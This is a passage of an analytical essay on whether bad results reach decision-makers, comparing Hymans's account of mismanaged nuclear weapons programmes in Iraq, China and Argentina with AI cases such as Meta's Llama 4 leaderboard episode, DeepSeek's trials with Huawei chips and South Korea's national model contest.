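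A better study would start with a list of claims, chosen before anyone knew which were false, and follow all of them. Epoch AI's comparison of GPQA scores comes closer, because it began with what developers had reported rather than with known scandals. The 722 manuscripts would also suit such a study. Mathematicians could pick 50 at random, pay experts to check them and publish the results, including the cases the experts could not decide. If five of the 50 had serious errors, the estimated error rate would be 10 percent, with a 95 percent range of roughly 3 to 22 percent. The checking would take perhaps four years of expert time, far less than checking everything, and would give a much better picture of the collection than the three withdrawals do.

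## Whether bad results reach the people who decide

Outsiders can often refute a false claim about an AI model within days, but only if they have access to the evidence. In a secret programme, the ruler depends on what his own staff tell him. Jacques Hymans examined how that relationship goes wrong in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), which tries to explain why countries that started later took longer to build a nuclear weapon.

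McAllister, Chase and colleagues (2013) give the numbers in *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3*, a debate with Hymans about the book. All seven states that set out to build a bomb between the 1940s and the 1960s succeeded, taking seven years on average. Of the ten that have tried since 1970, three succeeded, taking 17 years on average.

If the ten successes had fallen at random among the 17 attempts, all seven early projects would have succeeded only about six times in 1,000. Luck is therefore a poor explanation, but the figures don't show that management was the cause, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970 and export controls followed. The average of 17 years also comes from only three countries, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea.

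### Hymans's theory

Hymans's argument has four steps:

1. A bomb project needs many specialists to work together for years on problems that nobody can solve by giving orders.
2. They do this well when managers give them ample resources, let them control their own work and win their emotional commitment, usually by appealing to national pride.
3. A ruler who interferes with their methods, appointments and deadlines destroys that commitment, and the specialists start competing for his favour or leave.
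4. The project then stalls for years, however much the ruler spends on it.

How likely a ruler is to interfere depends on the state. Under neopatrimonial rule, leaders govern through personal loyalty and patronage and override professional procedure. At the other extreme, officials follow rules that even the leader finds hard to break. Most countries are somewhere in between and can move in either direction.

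In a lecture reported in University of Louisville's *Grawemeyer winner says scientists hold key to nuclear weapons success* (2024), Hymans said that the developing countries that failed had outspent the developed countries that succeeded. In badly run states, he said, "the big man gets to choose".

Iraq is his main example. Its programme moved slowly through most of the 1980s under the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar. Saddam Hussein's police had jailed Jafar early in the decade after he protested against a colleague's arrest, and Saddam then put him back to work. In May 1987 Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, began to take over. According to *You Can't Always Get What You Want* (Hibbs, 2013), Kamel abruptly switched from one method of enriching uranium to another, bought equipment on the black market to make up for lost time and intimidated the scientists with unrealistic deadlines.

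Two weeks after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, Kamel ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. When the war ended in 1991, his preferred method had produced no enriched uranium. The whole effort had taken ten years and about a billion dollars.

In *Jacques E. C. Hymans*, an interview for The Diplomat, Keck asked why China had done so much better under another dictator. Hymans replied that Iraq's scientists were never secure in their jobs, so they split into factions that cared more about appearing to make progress than about making it. In China, the Communist Party could sometimes restrain Mao Zedong. Nie Rongzhen, the military leader in charge of the bomb project, used this limited protection to keep politics away from his scientists. They tested a bomb in October 1964, after about five years of serious work.

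Hymans argues that China's nuclear programme deteriorated after Mao launched the Cultural Revolution in 1966. China still tested a hydrogen bomb in June 1967, but much of the work on it came before the upheaval, so the test is only weak evidence against his argument.

### The reviewers' objections

The reviewers in McAllister and colleagues' roundtable admired Hymans's book and accepted that bad management slows nuclear projects, but they were less sure that the type of state explains how well a project is managed. Matthew Fuhrmann pointed out that the Soviet Union under Stalin was neopatrimonial but ran the second most efficient project in history. The United States ran the most efficient one, although it scored below Britain, France, Israel and South Africa on the index of government quality that Hymans used. Fuhrmann thought that Hymans had dismissed other explanations too quickly, such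 as how badly a leader wants the bomb. The United States, for instance, was fighting a world war during its project.

Gaurav Kampani examined the Iraqi evidence and found that it didn't fit very well. Saddam left his scientists largely alone from 1981 to 1987, and they still achieved little. Kampani blamed much of this on Jafar, who kept groups of researchers from talking to each other and insisted on his own technical choice over a proven one. Iraq also lacked skilled staff and industry. In Kampani's reading, Mao interfered more than Saddam did, and China succeeded anyway.

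Hymans replied that institutions create tendencies, which exceptional people such as Nie and Kamel can overcome or make worse. He also described a struggle inside China between Mao's faction and a more rule-bound one around President Liu Shaoqi, and said the nuclear programme did well when Liu's side was ahead.

That account of China is believable, but it makes the theory hard to refute. If a neopatrimonial state succeeds, Hymans can look for a good manager or a helpful faction, and in a large country he will probably find one. His classifications also depend heavily on judgement. India scored about the same as Yugoslavia on the index, but he classes it as a rare developing country with strong institutions. He admits that the index is crude and that the field needs better measures.

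Kampani also asked why Iraq succeeded with ballistic missiles and chemical weapons if Saddam's state was so bad at managing science. Hymans agreed that somebody should compare technologies, but didn't answer the question. Feedback may be part of the answer, since Iraqi engineers could fire a modified missile and see where it landed, and the army used both kinds of weapon against Iran. These projects were also easier, and Iraq could buy much of what it needed from abroad, so this comparison can't show how much the quick results helped.

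Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer gives a different account in *Unclear Physics* (2016), which compares Iraq with Libya using archives and interviews with people from both programmes. She stresses state capacity, the ability of public institutions to run and supervise complicated work. Saddam and Muammar Gaddafi had weakened their own institutions to protect themselves, so they had less control over their nuclear programmes than outsiders assumed. In her view, Iraq nearly succeeded but Libya never came close.

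Hymans and Braut-Hegghammer disagree about how close Iraq was to a bomb, and so about how badly the project's managers had failed. Their accounts also suggest different remedies. If meddling was the main problem, Saddam should have left the scientists alone. But if he couldn't supervise them, leaving them alone was part of the problem, and the project seems to have drifted unchecked from 1981 to 1987.

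### What the rulers could have known

None of the failed projects in Iraq, Libya, Yugoslavia or Argentina reached an explosive test. But a ruler could tell without a test that he was a long way from a bomb, because a bomb needs enough enriched uranium or plutonium, and anyone can weigh the material. International inspectors later found that the older Iraqi method had produced only about 1.3 kilograms of enriched uranium, on average far below weapons grade.

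Saddam's government evidently knew that the project was late, because Kamel took it over, but it is less clear that anyone at the top knew why. A low output figure doesn't show whether the method is wrong, the staff are incompetent or the country's factories can't make the parts. The scientists who could have explained it had competing careers to protect, and a man the regime had already jailed had good reason to be careful about what he said. Kamel acted on the bad result and, according to Hymans, made things worse.

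Kampani thinks this is the central difficulty. Political leaders are generalists, so they can motivate or frighten experts but can't easily judge them. Other institutions normally judge the experts, but they usually don't have access to a secret project.

Argentina's president, Juan Perón, had the same difficulty in an extreme form. He fell out with the country's scientists and trusted an Austrian, Ronald Richter, who claimed to have mastered nuclear fusion. Perón announced the success in March 1951. The following year he sent Argentine scientists to inspect the project, and their own radiation detectors registered nothing. He closed it within months. Perón could have ordered this quick, cheap test before the announcement.

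China's leaders were better informed. In 1961, during a famine and after the Soviet Union had withdrawn its help, they argued about whether to give up on the bomb. They sent a general, Zhang Aiping, to tour the mines, factories and laboratories, and he reported that a test in 1964 was possible if the ministries cooperated. The test took place on 16 October 1964. Historians might well have paid less attention to his report if the test had been late, but the leaders still had a dated forecast from someone who had inspected the work himself.

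Missing feedback can't explain every failure. When Marshal Tito ordered a Yugoslav bomb after India's test in 1974, many of the scientists he needed had emigrated. With more accurate reports, he would have learned sooner that the project was hopeless, but he would still have lacked those scientists.

### Four conditions for useful feedback

An AI programme produces far more results than any of these projects did. Fast experiments will help it correct its mistakes only if people measure the results honestly, report them to the people who decide, compare them with outsiders' results and act on them. The experiments can continue even if one of these steps fails.

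A team can mislead itself without lying, for instance by tuning its new method far more than the old one. *Meta Superintelligence* (Patel, Ontiveros and Zhou, 2025) describes a subtler case at OpenAI. While developing GPT-4.5, the company tested models on its internal code, which it believed was absent from the training data. The results were encouraging until researchers realised, partway through the main run, that staff had pasted some of that code from public sources, so the model was partly reproducing what it had memorised. The paper doesn't name its source for this, so the details are uncertain, but the same thing could happen to any careful team.

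Livermore was a well-run laboratory, yet its director stopped written corrections about the X-ray laser from leaving it. In a large organisation, bad results can fail to reach the top without anybody giving an order. Suppose a programme runs 1,000 experiments and 200 succeed. Three layers of managers each pass on every success but only half of the failures they receive, so the number of failures reported falls from 800 to 400, then 200, then 100. The minister sees 200 successes and 100 failures, a success rate of two thirds, when the true rate is one fifth.

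Running 10,000 experiments would not change the minister's impression. Bad results are more likely to reach the people who decide when tests are rare. Officials know when a nuclear test is due, and the president will ask how it went, but no president asks about one experiment among thousands.

A programme can improve every quarter and still fall behind. If its model goes from 40 to 50 percent on a benchmark in a year while a rival's goes from 45 to 70, a chart that shows only the programme's own scores will make it look successful.

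*Action.* A leader may hear the bad news and carry on because he has already spent the money or has no other plan, or he may respond as Kamel did. To act well on a bad result, he needs some understanding of its cause, so he usually needs to keep the people who know about it.

### Llama 4 and Behemoth

Meta, the owner of Facebook, released two Llama 4 models on 5 April 2025. Meta announced that an experimental chat version of one of them, Maverick, had scored 1417 on LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena. On this leaderboard, people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. If one model's score is d points higher than another's, it should win a share of their contests equal to

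1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 100 points therefore means winning about 64 percent of the time. Meta's score put the model second in the world.

Users quickly noticed that the version on the leaderboard was not the one they could download. Willison (2025) reposted LMArena's 8 April statement, which said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to please human voters. LMArena then added the downloadable version, which ranked about 32nd. In Meta's defence, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that no rule specifically forbade customised models, and that the model's name included the word "Experimental". A Meta vice-president denied a separate rumour that the company had trained its models on test questions.

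Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the leaderboard in a single month before the release. If the scores of 27 equally good variants had a standard deviation of 10 points, the best would score about 20 points above the average by luck alone. A lead of 20 points means winning only 53 matchups in 100 instead of 50, so luck probably explains little of the fall from second place to 32nd, and Meta's customisation mattered more.

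Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with Meta, and they acknowledged that they had submitted models to the leaderboard. LMArena disputed parts of the study. But the count of 27 comes from the leaderboard's traffic and doesn't depend on the researchers' opinion of Meta.

In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, said that "Results were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* relays these remarks from his interview with the Financial Times. He says Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was upset, lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation. LeCun didn't run that organisation, disagreed with its approach and was leaving to start his own company, so he had no reason to describe it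 kindly. But his account fits the public record, and it suggests that Zuckerberg had expected better results than he got.

Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model, was a more expensive problem. In April Meta said Behemoth was still training but already beat GPT-4.5 and two other leading models on several science and mathematics benchmarks. Forty days after the Llama 4 launch, Reuters' *Meta delays release of its 'Behemoth' AI model, WSJ reports* (2025) relayed a newspaper report that engineers were struggling to improve the model significantly and that staff were asking whether it was enough of an advance to release.

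By July, Meta had finished training Behemoth but was holding it back because it performed poorly in internal tests, according to a New York Times report summarised in Slashdot's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab Considers Shift To Closed AI Model*. In August the newspaper reported that Meta had abandoned Behemoth and was developing a new model from scratch, according to Slashdot's *Mark Zuckerberg Plans To Shake Up Meta's AI Efforts, Again* (2025).

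Patel and colleagues give the most detailed explanation of what went wrong. They believe that Meta put some design choices into the model without first comparing small models trained with and without them. One divided a text into fixed blocks, and in most of the model's layers a word could draw only on earlier words in its own block. This made long chains of reasoning difficult, and Meta apparently lacked the tests that would have revealed the problem. The company also changed its source of web data during the run, before anyone had tried the cleaning process at that scale. Researchers pursued competing directions, and nobody in charge decided between them.

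This is the analysts' reconstruction, not a finding by Meta. If they are right, one of the world's richest companies had plenty of chips and still skipped experiments that needed little compute, so this kind of failure can happen without a dictator.

Zuckerberg acted on the results. The Decoder's *Zuckerberg considered external AI systems as Meta faces setbacks in AI race* reports that he replaced key executives, invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI and considered using rivals' models. He announced a superintelligence laboratory in June, and Gizmodo's *Is Meta’s Superintelligence Overhaul a Sign Its AI Goals Are Struggling?* reports that Meta split it into four groups less than two months later.

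It is harder to say whether he acted well. After Meta announced the new laboratory, the teams on Behemoth stopped testing the model, so the company may have learned less from the failure than it could have. Meta recognised the failure within months, but Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) mentions that the next generation, code-named Avocado, was still to come in April 2026, a year after Llama 4.

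The public could check only some of Meta's claims. Anyone could download Maverick, so the leaderboard claim lasted about three days. Meta never released Behemoth, so outsiders have never been able to test its April claims about that model, some of which may have been true.

### DeepSeek and Huawei's chips

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to the best American ones on several tests. According to the Financial Times in August 2025, Chinese authorities then encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's Ascend chips instead of Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried to train its next model, R2, on the Ascend chips but kept running into technical problems. Huawei sent a team of engineers to DeepSeek's offices, but DeepSeek still couldn't complete a successful training run.

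DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept working with Huawei on running the finished model, which is less demanding. The newspaper's sources said these problems were the main reason DeepSeek missed a planned launch in May, though preparing the data had also taken longer than expected.

If this account, which comes from unnamed people, is accurate, the bad results reached DeepSeek's managers, who changed their plan within months even though the authorities had wanted a different result. A training run that keeps failing is hard to present as a success, and DeepSeek could compare the Ascend chips with Nvidia's, which it already knew well.

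A week after the newspaper's report, DeepSeek released V3.1 and said it had chosen the model's number format for the next generation of Chinese chips. In December it released V3.2, and admitted in its technical report that the model had less world knowledge than leading closed models because DeepSeek had used less compute. V4 followed in 2026. DeepSeek kept making progress, though it had apparently dropped the name R2.

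DeepSeek could change course because it had Nvidia chips and because the authorities had encouraged it rather than ordered it. A state laboratory with only domestic chips would have had to keep trying or admit failure to the officials who chose the chips. The public doesn't know what DeepSeek told the government, or whether officials changed their advice to anyone else.

The episode also doesn't show that large models can't be trained on Huawei's chips. In May 2025 Huawei described training a model with 718 billion parameters on about 6,000 of them. Both accounts could be correct, since Huawei's engineers know the chips far better than DeepSeek's did, but Huawei also has an obvious interest in reporting success.

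### South Korea's contest

In August 2025 South Korea's science ministry chose five teams to build national AI models: Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, NC AI and Upstage. It supported them with chips, data and money for staff, and planned to eliminate teams about every six months until two remained. The goal was to reach at least 95 percent of the performance of leading foreign models. The ministry also wanted the models to be Korean, which it took to mean that teams should train them from scratch, starting with random parameters.

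On 1 January 2026 Ko Suk-hyun, who runs another Korean AI company, claimed that Upstage had derived its model from one by the Chinese company Z.ai. He had compared the parameters of the two models' normalisation layers and found them very similar. The usual measure for two lists of numbers, u and v, is

similarity = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

A similarity near 1 normally suggests a common origin, but lists of normalisation parameters from unrelated models also point in much the same direction, because these parameters usually start at 1 and stay positive. For example, two independent lists that each have an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2 will have a similarity of about 1 / (1 + 0.2²), or 0.96.

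Upstage showed its training records and saved checkpoints at a public session the next day. Ko apologised on 3 January. A false accusation can evidently end as quickly as a false claim if the accused has kept good records and shows them.

Critics then turned to Naver's model and found that its image-processing parameters were more than 99 percent similar to those of a component of Alibaba's Qwen. Most of these parameters are scattered around zero, so two unrelated sets would have a similarity close to zero. Naver admitted using the component but argued that the language model at the core was its own work.

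On 15 January the ministry announced the results of the first round. Teams could earn up to 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for expert review and 25 for users' opinions. Naver was among the top four on points, but the ministry removed it for failing the independence requirement. It also eliminated NC AI because of its score. The ministry had planned to drop only one team, so it opened an extra place, which later went to Motif Technologies.

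In this state programme, bad news reached the officials in charge and had consequences. The teams had published their models, and competitors had the skill and motive to inspect them. But critics did much of the checking, in public, after the ministry had been supporting the teams for months. The rules on foreign components were also vague enough for Naver to think, or at least argue, that it had complied.

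The dispute was about the models' origin rather than their quality. By removing a team that had scored well, the ministry showed it would enforce independence even if performance suffered. Whether the programme can reach 95 percent of the foreign models' performance is a separate question that depends heavily on which benchmarks it uses.

### Two views of a state programme

The optimistic view is that an AI programme can't stay wrong for long. Its engineers can train a medium-sized model in weeks and see that the forecast was too high. Its leaders can also judge the product as Saddam never could. A minister who knows nothing about machine learning can put the same 50 questions to the national model and a foreign one, and see which gives better answers. Customers and talented researchers can make the same comparison and leave. Meta lost its reputation for the best open models within months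 and, despite its wealth, could not persuade people otherwise.

On this view, rulers may still meddle, but they will see the results before they have wasted ten years. DeepSeek's managers found out about the chips in time to change their plans. A ruler who insists on a bad idea will visibly fall behind rivals who don't.

The pessimistic view is that all of this depends on competition, and a state can protect its programme from competition. It can ban foreign models, require government offices to use the national one, keep failed runs secret and pick benchmarks that suit its model. Most importantly, it can copy other programmes' work.

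A developer can have a strong model write a large number of answers and train a weaker model on them, a process often called distillation. Epoch AI reports scores for models that DeepSeek made by training existing Qwen models on R1's output:

| Benchmark | R1 | Copy with 32 billion parameters | Copy with 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics) | 97.3% | 94.3% | 83.9% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 79.8% | 72.6% | 28.9% |
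| GPQA (science questions) | 71.5% | 62.1% | 33.8% |

The larger copy gets 97 percent of R1's score on MATH, so it would meet a target like South Korea's if MATH were the only benchmark. On GPQA it gets only 87 percent of R1's score. The tiny copy scores respectably on MATH, but on GPQA it does little better than the 25 percent expected from guessing.

Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens can be enough to distil R1. By the usual formula, training a 32-billion-parameter model on that many tokens takes about 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP. At 40 percent of an H100's rated speed, this is roughly 540 chip-hours, or about $1,100 at $2 an hour. The developer also needs a starting model, which it can download, and R1's answers to train on, which will probably cost more than the training. Even so, a failing programme could easily afford to distil R1.

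Copying is a bigger problem for AI than foreign help was for nuclear projects. Hymans argues that badly run projects got far less out of foreign assistance than well-run ones because they couldn't absorb it. But a badly run laboratory can download a model and have it running in an afternoon. If the minister then tries his 50 questions on it, the answers may be good, and he won't find out that his laboratory can't train such a model itself.

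Epoch AI guesses that distillation can make up for having several times less compute than the leaders, but probably not ten times less. Developers can also keep their best models to themselves. A programme that relies on copying will tend to stay behind, and it will struggle if it loses access to the models it copies.

Copying may be sensible for a government that only wants a useful model, but it is a failure when leaders believe they are paying for the ability to build models independently. Comparing models' answers can't reveal copying. The training records that Upstage showed its critics could reveal it, because they cover the whole run from random parameters onwards. Leaders can demand such records and have someone outside the programme examine them. Optimists are right that the evidence exists and is easy to check, but they assume too readily that someone will ask for it.

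### What nobody has seen from closed programmes

None of the AI cases is a secret state programme. Meta and DeepSeek are private companies, and South Korea held an open contest in a democracy with a free press. The Emirati university behind K2 Think had state backing, but it published its data. These cases show that feedback can work when outsiders have access or managers are free to change course, whereas Hymans's theory is about places where neither is true.

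The closest thing to inside evidence may come from a dispute over Huawei, which the Chinese state strongly supports. In July 2025 an anonymous group claimed that one of Huawei's Pangu models derived from Alibaba's Qwen, which Huawei denied. Someone who claimed to work on Pangu then published a long account of copying and internal pressure, but nobody has publicly confirmed the writer's identity or the story.

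Historians know a good deal about Iraq's nuclear programme because, after the country lost a war, inspectors went through its factories and scientists later gave interviews and wrote memoirs. No comparable record exists for a closed AI programme. To test Hymans's theory on one, researchers would need the full list of training runs, including those managers stopped, the forecasts made beforehand, and the reports ministers received. They could then compare the date engineers first recorded a failure with the date the minister read about it. They would also need the same records from closed programmes that succeeded, because otherwise they could easily blame failure on delays that successful programmes had too.
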